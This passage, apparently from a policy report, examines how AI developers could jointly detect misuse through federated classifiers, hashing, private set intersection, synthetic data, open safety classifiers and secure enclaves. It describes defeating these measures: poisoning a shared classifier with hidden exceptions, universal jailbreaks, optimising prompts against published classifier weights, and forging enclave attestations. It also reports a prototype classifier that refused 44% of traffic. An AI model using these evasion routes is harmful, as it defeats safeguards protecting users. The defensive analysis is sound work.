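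One solution is a range proof, a cryptographic proof that a hidden number lies between two limits. *RoFL* (2021) describes a system in which each participant sends an encrypted update with a proof that every parameter is within a range set by the coordinator. If the limits were −2 and 2, the sixth developer in the earlier example could not produce a valid proof for −8. But it could still send −2, which would make the mean 0.53 instead of roughly 1. Range proofs block extreme values, but they do not detect a small update designed to mislead.

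Range proofs also require a lot of computing resources. *Secure and Verifiable Data Collaboration with Low-Cost Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2023) compared three earlier systems, including RoFL, and all three ran out of memory with a million parameters. For one of them, resource use grew roughly in proportion to the number of parameters. The paper proposes a more efficient method, and large developers could use bigger machines. Range proofs would be easiest for Jayathilaka's single layer, which has 385 parameters, and much harder for a standalone text model.

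Grouped aggregation is simpler. The coordinator divides participants into random groups, uses secure aggregation within each group, and applies a robust rule to the groups' averages. Suppose it pairs the six developers like this:

| Pair | Updates | Average |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1.0 and 1.1 | 1.05 |
| Second | 0.9 and 1.0 | 0.95 |
| Third | 1.2 and −8 | −3.4 |

The median of the three averages is 0.95, close to the honest result. Averaging also makes honest inputs more alike, which is why Karimireddy and colleagues recommend it when participants have different data. But pairing turns one bad developer out of six into one bad group out of three. Two bad developers in different pairs would control the median, and three groups are too few for Krum's guarantee.

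Pairs also weaken privacy, because the coordinator learns the total of each pair's updates instead of one total for all six. Groups of three would hide more, but there would be only two groups, and the median of two numbers is their average. Grouping works much better with dozens of participants than with six.

A practical compromise for a small group would be to use secure aggregation, test the combined classifier thoroughly, and add range proofs if the classifier is small enough. Testing could prevent the release of a damaged version, but it would not identify the developer responsible.

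### When every service runs the same classifier

Even without poisoning, an attack that gets past a shared classifier at one company may work at all of them. Separate classifiers prevent this, but they give an abuser who moves between services more chances to find one that misses the abuse.

Suppose a new attack has a 20% chance of getting past any given classifier, and that different classifiers fail independently. The chances for six developers are:

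| Arrangement | Attack works on at least one service | Attack works on all six |
|---|---|---|
| Six separate classifiers | 74% | 0.006% |
| One joint classifier | 20% | 20% |
| Joint classifier plus six local ones | 15% | 0.001% |

Using only the joint classifier leaves fewer gaps for someone who needs just one service, but any failure affects every service that uses it. Keeping a local classifier alongside it gives the best result on both measures. The actual advantage would be smaller, because developers train their classifiers on similar attacks and the classifiers would therefore not fail independently.

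Flagging every conversation that either classifier flags also increases false alarms. If each has a false positive rate of 0.1%, the two together could flag up to 0.2% of harmless conversations, or 20,000 a day on a service that handles 10 million. Developers could raise both thresholds or combine the scores, but they would then miss some misuse.

Combining two classifiers helps only if both are reasonably good. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) tested two prompt injection detectors built on the same small language model. One wrongly flagged 4.2% of harmless prompts but missed every directly harmful request. The other caught 99.8% of attacks but wrongly flagged 82.4% of harmless prompts. Separately trained detectors can evidently make very different mistakes, but combining these two would not produce a usable system.

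To keep their local classifiers independent, developers should not train them on the joint classifier's verdicts. Otherwise, a hidden exception in the joint classifier could spread to the local ones. Linear probes like Anthropic's would be a good choice for the local classifiers.

### Testing, releasing and withdrawing a version

Overall accuracy hardly changed in the experiments with hidden exceptions, so in the held-out tests before each release, separate results for each kind of misuse and each language would matter more. Testers could also take confirmed cases of misuse, change details that shouldn't affect the score, and check that it stays high. This might reveal some hidden exceptions, but no test set can cover every phrase that could trigger one.

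A staged release would quickly reveal a rise in false alarms, but a rise in missed misuse could go unnoticed for weeks. If a developer with 10 million daily conversations used the new classifier on 1% of them, a false positive rate of 0.1% would produce about 100 false flags a day, and the developer would see within a day if that rate doubled. If the whole service had only 100 cases of misuse a day, the same 1% of conversations would contain about one.

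Developers could find misses sooner by first running the new version on all traffic while the old one still made the decisions. Staff would then review a sample of the conversations on which the two disagreed, prioritizing confirmed misuse that the new version failed to flag. This check would not reveal attacks that both versions missed, so it complements the held-out tests.

If a version of the classifier is damaged, the developers need an audit to find the source. Outside auditors could inspect a sample of each developer's labels on its own premises, so no conversations would leave the company. The group could also retrain the classifier several times, leaving out one developer each time, to see when the fault disappears. With six developers, this would take six extra training runs. The comparison would also reveal something about each omitted developer's data, so the group should use it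 only when there is evidence of a problem.

Developers can easily roll back the classifier if each of them keeps earlier versions, but they may have to go back further than the most recent one. If a hidden exception entered the classifier in March and nobody found it until June, they would have to return to February's version and would lose what the classifier had learned since. They could then retrain it on the later data without the faulty examples. In the meantime, their local classifiers would still cover some of the newer attacks.

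## Can developers match known prompts and accounts without revealing them?

A jointly trained classifier has to recognise misuse that doesn't exactly match its training examples. Developers could try the simpler task of recognising a prompt or an account that a rival has already caught. This takes only a comparison, so they don't have to agree on a model or send updates that might leak user data. Social media companies already compare signals this way to find terrorist content and child abuse.

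### Exact hashes

A hash function gives identical texts the same short code. With SHA-256, a common choice, the code is always 256 bits long, and different texts practically never share one. Developer A could hash its confirmed jailbreaks and send the codes to developer B, which would hash each incoming prompt and look for a match. The lookup takes very little computation, and B would normally learn a jailbreak's wording only if one of its own users sent it.

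However, changing a single word in the text changes about half the bits in its code, so the new code has no recognisable relation to the old one. Developers can remove accidental differences by ignoring capitals, punctuation and extra spaces before hashing. They can also hash every run of, say, 20 words, which would catch a jailbreak that people copy from a forum and wrap around their own questions. Neither measure catches someone who rewords the whole text.

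Hashes give little protection to items that are easy to guess. The older but still common format for internet addresses, IPv4, allows about 4.3 billion of them. A computer that calculates a billion hashes a second could hash them all in under five seconds, then look up any hash it received. Ten-digit phone numbers would take ten seconds. There are too many possible email addresses to try them all, but a rival could hash its own customers' addresses and millions more from old data breaches. Adding a secret to each item before hashing would stop outsiders but not participants, who all need the same secret for their hashes to match.

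### Similarity hashes and embeddings

Similarity hashes give similar texts similar codes. One method, SimHash, hashes each word, then sets each bit of the final code to the more common value at that position among the word hashes. Changing one word in fifty alters few of the bits, so the number of differing bits shows how different two texts are. But SimHash compares words, so a thorough paraphrase looks like a new text.

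Embeddings compare meaning and can therefore catch paraphrases, but they reveal much more. Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, trained one model to guess a text from its embedding and another to correct the guess up to five times. They tested it on prompts of 60 to 80 characters, about the length of an ordinary question. These are the shares it recovered exactly, ignoring capitals and surrounding spaces:

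| Embedding model | General requests | Health-related requests |
|---|---|---|
| GTR-base (open) | 11.1% | 14.8% |
| Mistral's mistral-embed | 18.5% | 31.6% |
| OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small | 24.5% | 47.4% |

Health questions often follow set phrases, which may explain the higher rates. Long jailbreaks could be harder to recover. According to the overview in *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026), such attacks need either access to the embedding model or a leaked set of texts with their embeddings. Developers comparing embeddings would all have to use the same model, so every participant would have the access an attacker needs.

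Gill, Isak and Dressman (2025), in *BinaryShield*, describe a compromise designed at Microsoft. The system removes personal details from a suspicious prompt, computes an embedding and keeps only the sign of each number, as a 1 or a 0. It then flips some of these bits at random. The chance of keeping a bit is

e^α / (e^α + 1)

where a smaller α means more noise. With α = 2, the system keeps about 88% of the bits. Two services that fingerprint the same prompt would then get results that differ in about 21% of positions, whereas unrelated prompts should differ in closer to half, so matching still works.

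BinaryShield had an F1 score of 0.94 for matching, compared with 0.77 for SimHash, where 1 is perfect. In a test at the scale of a large company, it linked related attacks with 79.2% accuracy, or 93% of the accuracy of unprotected embeddings.

The formal privacy guarantee is weaker than it looks because it covers each bit separately. If a fingerprint has 1,000 bits and α = 2, adding the privacy loss across bits gives a total ε of up to 2,000, and even an ε of 25 offers no practical protection. The fingerprints' safety therefore depends on how hard it is to reconstruct text from them. Gill and colleagues also designed the system for separate services within one company. Rival developers would have more reason to attack each other's fingerprints, so they should share fingerprints only for confirmed attacks.

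### Private set intersection

Private set intersection lets two parties find the items they both hold while learning almost nothing about the rest. It solves the guessing problem with a mathematical operation that each party can perform only with its own secret number. The version based on Diffie-Hellman key exchange works like this:

1. Developers A and B use the same public hash function to turn each flagged email address into a number.
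2. A raises its numbers to a secret power a and sends B the results. B does the same with its own numbers and a secret power b.
3. Each developer raises the numbers it received to its own secret power and returns them in the same order.
4. Both compare the final numbers. If h is the number for a shared account, then (h^a)^b = (h^b)^a, so the account gives the same result on both sides.

Suppose each developer has flagged four accounts, one of which is on both lists. A's secret power is 3 and B's is 5. After each step, they divide by 23 and keep only the remainder:

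| Developer and account | Number | After owner's power | After both powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, first | 2 | 8 | 16 |
| A, second | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| A, third | 4 | 18 | 3 |
| A, shared | 6 | 9 | **8** |
| B, shared | 6 | 2 | **8** |
| B, second | 8 | 16 | 2 |
| B, third | 9 | 8 | 6 |
| B, fourth | 12 | 18 | 13 |

In the last column, only 8 appears for both developers, so they share that account. B also received 8, 4 and 18 for A's other accounts, but B cannot check whether one of these belongs to a particular email address without knowing which power A used. With numbers this small, B could find that power by trying every possibility. Real systems use numbers with about 77 digits, and no ordinary computer can find the secret power for those in a reasonable time.

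Matching requires modest computation and data transfer. If each developer has a million accounts, each performs two million of these operations, which takes one processor core under two minutes at 20,000 operations a second. The developers exchange about 128 megabytes. *DP-PSI* (2022) reports tests of this kind of protocol with up to 268 million items on each side, using one large server. The data exchanged grew in proportion to the number of items.

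### Which lists to compare, and what still leaks

If developers A and B compare just their lists of banned accounts, they find only people both have already banned. To find an abuser it has missed, B must compare A's banned accounts with all its own customers. If B has 300 million accounts, it would send about 9.6 gigabytes and receive as much back, which is easy for a large company. Later comparisons would need to cover only new accounts and new bans. Only B should see the matches, since A would otherwise learn which of its banned users are B's customers.

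Even so, B learns that the people it matches used A's service and were banned from it. *DP-PSI* proposes obscuring the overlap by randomly leaving out some items and adding others. That might suit advertising statistics, but here an added item could put an innocent person under suspicion.

The protocol also does not check that the lists are genuine. B could add the email addresses of politicians or journalists to its customer list to find out whether A had banned them. Developers could limit this by capping the size of each list and letting an auditor check samples against real accounts.

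A more private variant reveals only how many entries two lists share. *Controlled Data Sharing for Collaborative Predictive Blacklisting* (2015) proposed this for organisations deciding whether to exchange lists of attackers. Comparing two lists of 200 items took about half a second, so one organisation could check 99 possible partners in under a minute. AI developers could use this variant to measure how common cross-service abuse is, which their published cases do not show. If almost none of one developer's banned accounts matched another's customers, a larger arrangement for matching accounts would hardly be worth setting up.

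A group can also require that several developers flag an account before anyone sees it. With the protocol in *Practical Traceable Over-Threshold Multi-Party Private Set Intersection* (2025), ten parties with 65,536 items each took 45 seconds to find the items that at least five of them held. A threshold of two among six AI developers would screen out many mistakes made by only one developer, but it would also delay action until a second developer flagged the same person.

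### Private matching by similarity

Ordinary private set intersection finds only exact matches, so changing a word prevents a match, as it does with hashes. "Fuzzy" versions look for pairs of items within a chosen distance of each other. But many earlier fuzzy protocols became far too inefficient as the number of dimensions grew, according to *Efficient Fuzzy Private Set Intersection from Secret-shared OPRF* (2026). Dimensions are the numbers that describe each item. A map position has two, while the embeddings in Jayathilaka's detector have 384.

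The work required by some protocols includes a factor of 2^d, where d is the number of dimensions. This factor is 256 for eight dimensions and a 116-digit number for 384. *Towards Scalable Fuzzy PSI via Efficient Fuzzy Matching* (2026) reports computation up to 145 times faster than before for two to eight dimensions. Its method for high dimensions avoids the exponential growth by assuming that the items in each party's set are well separated. A collection of jailbreaks would probably break that assumption because it contains many near-copies. Developers could keep one example from each group of near-copies, but nobody has shown that this works for prompts at the scale of a chatbot service.

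For now, developers that want to match reworded jailbreaks would do better to share fingerprints of the text, or the text itself with personal details removed. They can use private set intersection only for account indicators, which have to match exactly anyway and are poorly protected by hashing.

### The counter-terrorism hash database

The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), a non-profit that four technology companies founded in 2017, runs a database of hashes of terrorist images, videos and documents. When a member finds such material, it can add the hash and label it with the reason. Other members check uploads against the database and decide for themselves what to do about a match.

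At the end of 2025, GIFCT had 39 members and the database held about 2.4 million hashes of about 408,000 distinct items, or roughly six hashes per item, according to GIFCT's *2025 Annual and Transparency Report* (2026). Material from a single killing in Udaipur, India, accounted for 119,764 hashes, evidently because people circulate many versions of the same recording.

Only about 200 of the distinct items were texts, so the database is not a good precedent for matching prompts, though it is one for rivals sharing hashes. Images and videos spread as copies, while most people who misuse a chatbot write at least part of the prompt themselves.

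Members had given feedback on about 2% of the hashes, the same share that GIFCT (2025) reported for the previous year. Most of the feedback agreed with the labels, but there was so little that mistakes could easily go unnoticed. Civil-liberties groups, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation, have long objected that outsiders cannot inspect the hashed material. They fear that one company's error could lead many services to remove lawful posts, such as evidence of war crimes. GIFCT's *Hash-Sharing Database Review* describes changes that a working group convened by GIFCT recommended to make the database more transparent and accurate.

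Anthropic joined GIFCT in 2025, but GIFCT does not list it among the members that use the database or are connecting to it. Google, Meta and Microsoft are on that list, which is mostly services where users post content. X, a founding member, left in 2025 to focus on its own safety work.

### Lantern

The Tech Coalition, an alliance of 60 companies against online child sexual exploitation, launched a broader exchange called Lantern in 2023. By the end of 2025, 28 technology companies and three financial institutions had enrolled. Tech Coalition's *Lantern transparency report 2025* gives the signals they shared that year:

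| Signal | Number |
|---|---|
| Web addresses | 574,702 |
| Hashes | 369,230 |
| Keywords and prompts for generative AI | 32,729 |
| Account details | 6,941 |

Participants reported acting against about 31,500 accounts, 27,646 web addresses and 17,778 pieces of content, in addition to any action the original company had taken. In one case, Meta shared signals about a man who was distributing abuse material and coordinating exploitation that appeared to involve payments. Block, which runs the payment service Cash App, used the signals to find 18 connected accounts, and Microsoft found several Xbox accounts. On its own, Block would have struggled to recognise the payments as suspicious.

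Fifteen of the 31 companies contributed signals, a much larger share than in the US government's exchange of cyber-threat indicators. But more signals did not lead to more action. Of Lantern's totals to date, 2025 represents almost half the signals shared but less than a fifth of the accounts companies acted against. Changes in how companies count results may explain part of this. The Tech Coalition wants participants to send more recent signals and more account details, which had fallen in number.

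Lantern relies on rules for protection rather than private set intersection. Approved companies can read the signals in a restricted database on ThreatExchange, a platform that Meta developed. A company must review a case manually before sharing it, and recipients must investigate for themselves before acting. Lantern does not ban anyone automatically. When the suspected abuser is a child, companies take extra precautions and may send the details only to the service involved.

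AI developers are only beginning to take part in Lantern. Meta and Microsoft participate, but social media companies supplied all 5,641 signals about AI-generated abuse in 2025, most of them links to apps that create fake nude images. OpenAI has a seat on the Tech Coalition's board, and Stability AI and Nvidia joined the coalition in 2025, according to its *Annual transparency report 2025*. Companies have to apply to Lantern separately. The coalition planned a Lantern group for AI services in 2026, which could show whether chatbot companies find the signals useful.

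### When one mistake closes several accounts

If one developer confirms that someone is running a scam and shares their account indicators, another can look for the same person that day, without collecting examples or retraining a classifier. These indicators also work when the conversations look harmless, as they did at the dating-app studio that Anthropic exposed. An abuser can open a new email account in minutes, but replacing a payment card or phone number takes more effort, so developers have a better chance of a match if they share several details about each abuser.

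The same speed makes mistakes more harmful. Suppose someone uses six AI services, each of which wrongly bans one user in 10,000 every year. If the services make their mistakes independently, the person has about a 6 in 10,000 chance each year of losing at least one account and almost no chance of losing all six. If every service copied every ban, the chance of losing all six would rise to about 6 in 10,000. Among 100 million such users, about 60,000 would wrongly lose all six accounts each year.

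Account indicators can also point to the wrong person. A whole university may share one internet address, and phone companies reassign old numbers. Someone who steals an access key can get its owner banned.

BSR, a consultancy that the Tech Coalition hired to assess Lantern's effects on human rights, warned that companies might share mistaken signals and could compound the harm by acting together. It also warned that governments might press companies to share more. It gave the example of American companies banning content about transgender health in the name of child safety, and the bans then spreading through Lantern. AI developers face similar pressure over political content and security research, so they would need to publish a narrow list of the kinds of misuse for which they share accounts.

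Human review is the main defence against copied mistakes. B's staff can investigate the account's activity on B's own service and leave the account open if they find nothing wrong. But they would have little to examine when the account is new, which is also when A's warning is most useful. Instead of banning the user immediately, B could then lower the threshold at which its classifier sends that account's conversations for review. A fully automated ban could breach Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, which restricts automated decisions that seriously affect people. Agreeing in advance to ban the same people could also create competition-law problems for the developers.

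Users can appeal, but someone banned by B may not know that the suspicion came from A. B should tell users when another company's signal contributed to a ban, unless this would endanger an investigation. If A later reverses its decision, it should notify every recipient so that they can reconsider theirs, because deleting a signal does not reopen an account that another company has closed. Lantern participants deleted 44,210 signals in 2025, including 453 account details, mostly for reasons the Tech Coalition does not break down.

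It is hard to judge how well Lantern's safeguards work. The 2025 report counts accounts that companies acted against, but not those they later restored. Tech Coalition's *Lantern Transparency Report 2024* explains that researchers and campaign groups cannot join the programme. They therefore cannot check the signals themselves. AI developers that shared accounts could publish the number of successful appeals and let an independent auditor review a sample of bans.

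### What matching catches and what it misses

Each method suits a different kind of misuse:

| Misuse | Most suitable method |
|---|---|
| A jailbreak copied word for word | Exact hash |
| The same jailbreak with different wording | Similarity fingerprint or classifier |
| A banned user who reuses a card or phone number | Private set intersection |
| A scam in which each conversation looks harmless | Account matching, then human investigation |
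| A new kind of attack from an unknown user | Classifier that generalises |

Child-safety teams use hashes to find known images and classifiers to find new ones. The number of Tech Coalition members with image classifiers rose from 13 in 2022 to 41 in 2025. Classifiers take far more work to build. One member's detector for adults grooming children in Korean and English required labels for 50,000 conversations, and another member's software translated the English examples into Korean.

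AI developers would probably depend on classifiers even more than these teams do, because prompts vary more than circulating images. But account matching needs no training data and can show whether the same abusers use several services, so developers could try it before committing to joint training.

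## Would synthetic examples, a shared classifier or a secure enclave do the job?

Developers could also improve their classifiers without federated training. They could exchange synthetic examples, adopt a published classifier, or pool real conversations inside a secure enclave, which is hardware that none of them can look into.

### From a written list to training data

Anthropic calls the written list behind its synthetic training data a constitution. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, give entries from a list on chemical weapons. It permits explaining high-school chemistry and forbids purifying restricted chemicals. They turned such lists into training data in four steps:

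1. A language model without safety training wrote requests covering both sides of the list, then harmful and harmless replies. Another model filtered out accidental refusals.
2. Software multiplied the examples by translating them, rewording them and wrapping them in known jailbreaks.
3. A model without safety training read descriptions of jailbreak techniques and invented new attacks.
4. The researchers added harmless examples from outside contractors and trained the classifiers on the whole collection.

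About 183 active testers spent more than 3,000 hours trying to break the prototype, for rewards of up to $15,000. None found a jailbreak that got it to answer all ten test questions in even half the normal detail. But the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai.

A later version covered chemical weapons and had a much longer list of permitted content. It raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations. In automated tests with jailbreak techniques absent from its training, it cut the share of successful attacks from 86% to less than 5%. The classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* reports that participants in a bug bounty programme eventually found one universal jailbreak, meaning one that works on most forbidden questions in a subject.

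Cunningham and colleagues compared this design with its successors. The last column gives the computing cost as a percentage of the first system's:

| System | Serious weaknesses found | Real traffic refused | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% | 100% |
| One exchange classifier | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Small text classifier, then a larger one | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8% |
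| Linear probe, then a text classifier | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

The fall in cost is clearer than any difference in robustness. Experts outside the bounty programme also found universal jailbreaks for the third system, with automated tools and considerable effort.

Synthetic examples can therefore produce a usable classifier for a narrow subject. Even if the classifier's refusal rate is low across all traffic, it may be high for specialists. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic made Claude Fable 5 block about 85% fewer biology requests to reduce false positives.

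### Sharing the list, the generator or the examples

The list is the easiest part to share, if it is detailed enough. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) describes a separate document for each category of misuse. The harassment document has more than 300 lines, and each rule settles a borderline case. The same document supplies the classifier's instructions, the labelling guidelines and the test cases.

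A shared list would also handle conflicting rules better than averaging does. Developers could agree on narrow topics, and each could decide which to permit and which to forbid. OpenAI could forbid campaign leaflets while Anthropic permitted them, and each would generate its own training data. The main risk is that abusers could learn from a leaked list what developers look for and what they have overlooked.

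When one developer discovers a new attack, it could add a description to the list, and the others could generate examples of it. Classifiers can work very well against attacks their developer knows about. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that a new classifier for Claude Fable 5 blocked over 99% of attempts to use the jailbreak technique that had prompted US export controls. That figure covers a single technique, so it can't be used to predict how well the classifier will do against the next one.

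A developer still has to notice the attack in real traffic. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic has Claude rate the safety of each conversation just after replying. At a false positive rate of 1%, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier marked as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. Since June 2026, it has revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed. A developer could find new misuse this way, describe it without quoting any user, and send the description to its rivals. This would give the rivals much of what they hope to gain from federated training.

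The generator is harder to share. A model that readily writes harmful requests and replies is dangerous, and developers would be unwilling to give one to a competitor. Ordinary models are safer but less suitable. *Granite.Trust Policy Tools* (2026) warns that the "unsafe" examples they write reflect their own safety training instead of the policy in question. Many of these examples are harmless, and a classifier trained on them refuses too much. Many models' licences also forbid using their output to train other models, although developers could waive that rule for one another.

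Sharing the finished examples avoids these problems, and any kind of classifier can learn from them. Cunningham and colleagues trained their linear probe on about a quarter of the data they had used for text classifiers. Developers cannot average their probes, but each could use the shared examples to train one for its own model. People can also read the examples, so they are more likely to spot poisoning there than in a model update. For biological and chemical weapons, developers should share only the prompts, because the harmful replies could contain real instructions.

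### What invented examples miss

*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a report by Astroware AI, describes a classifier trained on about 1.2 million examples built around 2,940 subcategories. Each harmful subcategory has a harmless counterpart on the same topic with similar vocabulary, so that the classifier learns to judge intent instead of reacting to words such as "malware".

The report warns that generated prompts tend to be tidy and uniform, which makes a classifier look more accurate than it would be on real traffic. Astroware therefore modelled its prompts on real ones from public collections. It also had to correct an early version for which it had translated only the harmful examples, so the classifier learned to treat non-Latin scripts as dangerous and flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" with high confidence.

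O'Neill and colleagues report that classifiers trained on their synthetic data outperformed those trained on real data. However, for the public tests that came with training data, they showed the generator examples of unsafe prompts so that it would produce similar content. A developer with only a written list might not do as well.

Developers could make synthetic examples more realistic by training the generator on real conversations, but the generator might repeat parts of them. Training it with differential privacy can prevent this, and the guarantee covers any number of examples it later produces. But the noise added for privacy would probably hide an attack from ten accounts, as it would in federated training.

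This method suits harmless examples better, because ordinary ways of asking for help appear in millions of accounts. For rare attacks, staff could write the descriptions themselves. These would have no mathematical guarantee of privacy, but a reviewer could check that they contain nothing about a particular user.

### Open safety classifiers

Developers can already download safety classifiers and run them on their own servers, so no conversation has to leave the company. Meta released Llama Guard in 2023, and others have followed. *HaloGuard 1.0* compares several on seven public tests, with F1 scores out of 100:

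| Classifier | Parameters | Average F1 | F1 on ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 12 billion | 75.9 | 51.3 |
| Qwen3Guard | 8 billion | 86.2 | 68.9 |
| PolyGuard-Qwen | 7 billion | 87.0 | 71.5 |
| HaloGuard 1.0, small | 0.8 billion | 90.9 | 83.5 |
| HaloGuard 1.0, large | 4 billion | 92.1 | 84.5 |

ToxicChat consists of real users' messages to a chatbot, so it is closer to developers' traffic than most of the other tests. The comparison may favour HaloGuard, because its training data drew on the same public collections as four of the seven tests. HaloGuard's small version wrongly flagged 4.3% of harmless prompts, 43 times Anthropic's 0.1% target. The report gives 3.5% in one place and 4.7% in another for the large version. These tests contain many borderline prompts, so the rates on ordinary traffic should be lower.

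OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard instead takes a written policy along with each text it classifies, as AdaGuard and DynaGuard do. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) recommends it for harms that change quickly and for developers with too few examples to train a classifier. A developer that learned of a new attack could add a paragraph to the policy and use the updated policy immediately.

This flexibility reduces accuracy and speed. In OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), the larger model gave entirely correct answers for 46.3% of texts when applying several policies at once, compared with 52.2% for OpenAI's internal equivalent. A single wrong label made the whole answer wrong. OpenAI also found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better. Its internal tool is expensive to run, and safety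 reasoning took up to 16% of all computing in some launches, so OpenAI often uses small classifiers to decide which content the tool should examine.

With either kind of open classifier, developers would still need to exchange descriptions of the attacks they have recently seen. A published classifier reflects only the attacks in its training data, and a policy covers only those its writer has heard about.

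Publishing a classifier also gives attackers a copy to study. OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard with help from ROOST, a $27 million non-profit that OpenAI, Google, Discord and Roblox formed in 2025, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly*. ROOST's *A new milestone for open source safety infrastructure and transparency* presents it as an advantage that the release "can never be withdrawn or rolled back". That protects small companies that depend on the model, but it also means nobody can recall a version with a serious weakness.

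An attacker who has the shared classifier's parameters can try millions of wordings without risking a ban, and can calculate which changes lower the classifier's score. Developers can reduce this danger by training their copies further in private and running them alongside a linear probe.

Sharing classifiers for scams and harassment probably helps small developers more than it helps attackers. But a single successful attack with a biological weapon could be disastrous, so developers have good reason to keep their best classifiers for that threat private.

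### Sharing votes instead of parameters

Developers could also pass on what their private classifiers have learned without releasing them. In 2016, Nicolas Papernot and colleagues proposed a method called PATE, short for "private aggregation of teacher ensembles". For misuse detection, it would work like this:

1. Each developer trains its own classifier on its own conversations.
2. A coordinator sends every developer the same public or synthetic prompts.
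3. The classifiers vote "misuse" or "harmless" on each prompt. The coordinator adds noise to the count and records the majority's answer.
4. The coordinator trains a new classifier on the prompts and their recorded labels.

The new classifier is never trained on users' conversations, and the private classifiers can have entirely different designs. In the original experiments, 250 models voted on how to label images of handwritten digits. A new model trained on 100 noisy votes and a set of unlabelled images reached 98.0% accuracy, compared with 99.2% without privacy protection.

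With only six voters, the noise would often change the result. Suppose five of six classifiers vote "misuse", which is two votes more than a tie. The privacy guarantee used in earlier examples (ε = 0.5) requires noise of about 10.6 votes, so the coordinator would record the wrong label about 42% of the time. Each developer could instead divide its users among 50 classifiers, making 300 voters. If 250 of them voted "misuse", the count would be 100 above a tie, and the noise would almost never change the label. But each classifier would learn from far less data, and every recorded label would use up more of the privacy budget.

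Voting also makes new kinds of misuse harder to detect. If only one developer has seen a new jailbreak, at most 50 of the 300 classifiers will recognise it, and the other 250 can outvote them. PATE is therefore best for labelling common kinds of misuse on which most developers agree. Voting limits the influence of a dishonest developer in the same way.

Developers could exchange votes without the added noise, much as antivirus companies exchange verdicts through VirusTotal. A vote on an invented prompt reveals little about any user, but a rival that chose the prompts could use the votes to copy a classifier or find its gaps. A neutral coordinator should choose the prompts and release only the totals.

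### Training inside a secure enclave

A secure enclave would let developers train on real conversations from all of them without reading one another's. The processor encrypts the enclave's memory with keys that never leave the chip, which is meant to keep out even the machine's operator. Training would go as follows:

1. The developers agree on a training program, inspect its code and calculate its hash.
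2. The processor loads the program, hashes what it has loaded, and signs the result with a key that the manufacturer can vouch for. This signed statement is an attestation.
3. Each developer checks the signature and compares the two hashes. If they match, it sends the enclave the key to its encrypted conversations.
4. The program decrypts the conversations inside the enclave, trains the classifier, releases only the finished version and erases everything else.

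If training takes several sessions, the program can "seal" its data between them, encrypting it so that only the same program can decrypt it.

The classifier should be as accurate as one trained on an ordinary pool, because it is effectively trained on one. Rivals also get no model updates to study. The program can examine every example, which a coordinator cannot do under secure aggregation. It could test each developer's labels against trusted cases and reject a suspicious batch without showing it to anyone.

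Even with a secure enclave, the finished classifier may reveal something about its training data, and any conflicts between labels remain. The conversations also leave the developer's servers, although encrypted, so privacy law and customer contracts would restrict the use of enclaves more than the exchange of invented examples.

Speed is not a major obstacle. In 2024, Zhu and colleagues tested language models on Nvidia's H100, a graphics processor (GPU) that supports enclaves, and found that the protection slowed most typical queries by less than 7%. Most of the delay came from encrypting data on its way to and from the GPU. Training on many GPUs could slow down more, but a misuse classifier can be small enough to train on only a few. Astroware trained HaloGuard, a small classifier, in eight hours on two H100s, so even at half the speed it would finish within a day.

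Security is a greater concern. In 2018, researchers used a flaw called Foreshadow to extract the keys behind Intel's attestations. In 2025, researchers did the same to newer Intel and AMD processors with an attack called TEE.fail, which reads the traffic between processor and memory using equipment that cost less than $1,000. They could also fake the attestations that protect Nvidia's GPUs. TEE.fail requires physical access to the machine, which Intel and AMD do not promise to protect against. Whoever hosts the enclave has that access, so the host should not be one of the competing developers.

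An attacker with a forged attestation could trick developers into sending their keys to an ordinary program that saved every conversation. A breach of federated training would expose model updates, which reveal much less than conversations. Developers could limit the damage by pooling only confirmed misuse, with personal details removed. They could also keep the conversations on their own systems and use the enclave only to combine updates, as Swift does for banks.

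Enclaves already process private messages on a large scale. In 2025, WhatsApp began using them to run a language model that summarises unread messages, in a system designed so that Meta could not read the messages. But training a new model for several rival companies is harder than running a finished one for a single company.

Anthropic has tried another way to detect misuse without holding the data, using a service that keeps conversations in cloud storage controlled by the business customer (Anthropic, *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, 2026). In the beta version, the system flags possible misuse and customers investigate the alerts themselves (Abdullahi, *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta*, 2026). The privacy comes from the customer's control of the storage, so the service is a precedent for running detection where the data is stored, not for pooling data in an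 enclave. Anthropic may also have fewer confirmed cases to train on unless customers report what they find.

### How the methods compare

Developers should probably start by sharing attack descriptions and synthetic examples, which needs no joint infrastructure and lets them warn each other of an attack quickly. Training on real conversations is worth the extra trouble only if it catches misuse that classifiers trained on those examples miss. In that case, an enclave would offer better accuracy and checks on bad data, while federated training would expose less if the security failed.

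| Method | Data exposed | Ability to catch new attacks | Resistance to bad data | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic examples | The list and invented prompts | Good once someone describes the attack | Good, because people can read the examples | Anthropic uses them in production, and sharing needs only an agreement |
| Open classifier | Its parameters, to everyone | Poor until the next release, better if it reads a written policy | Depends on the publisher | Available now |
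| Secure enclave | The finished classifier, or the whole pool after a breach | Good if any participant has enough examples | Good if the program checks each example | In use for other tasks, untested among AI developers |
| Federated training | Model updates and the finished classifier | Good in principle, but noise and robust aggregation can hide rare attacks | Weak if secure aggregation hides each update | Tested by rivals in other industries |
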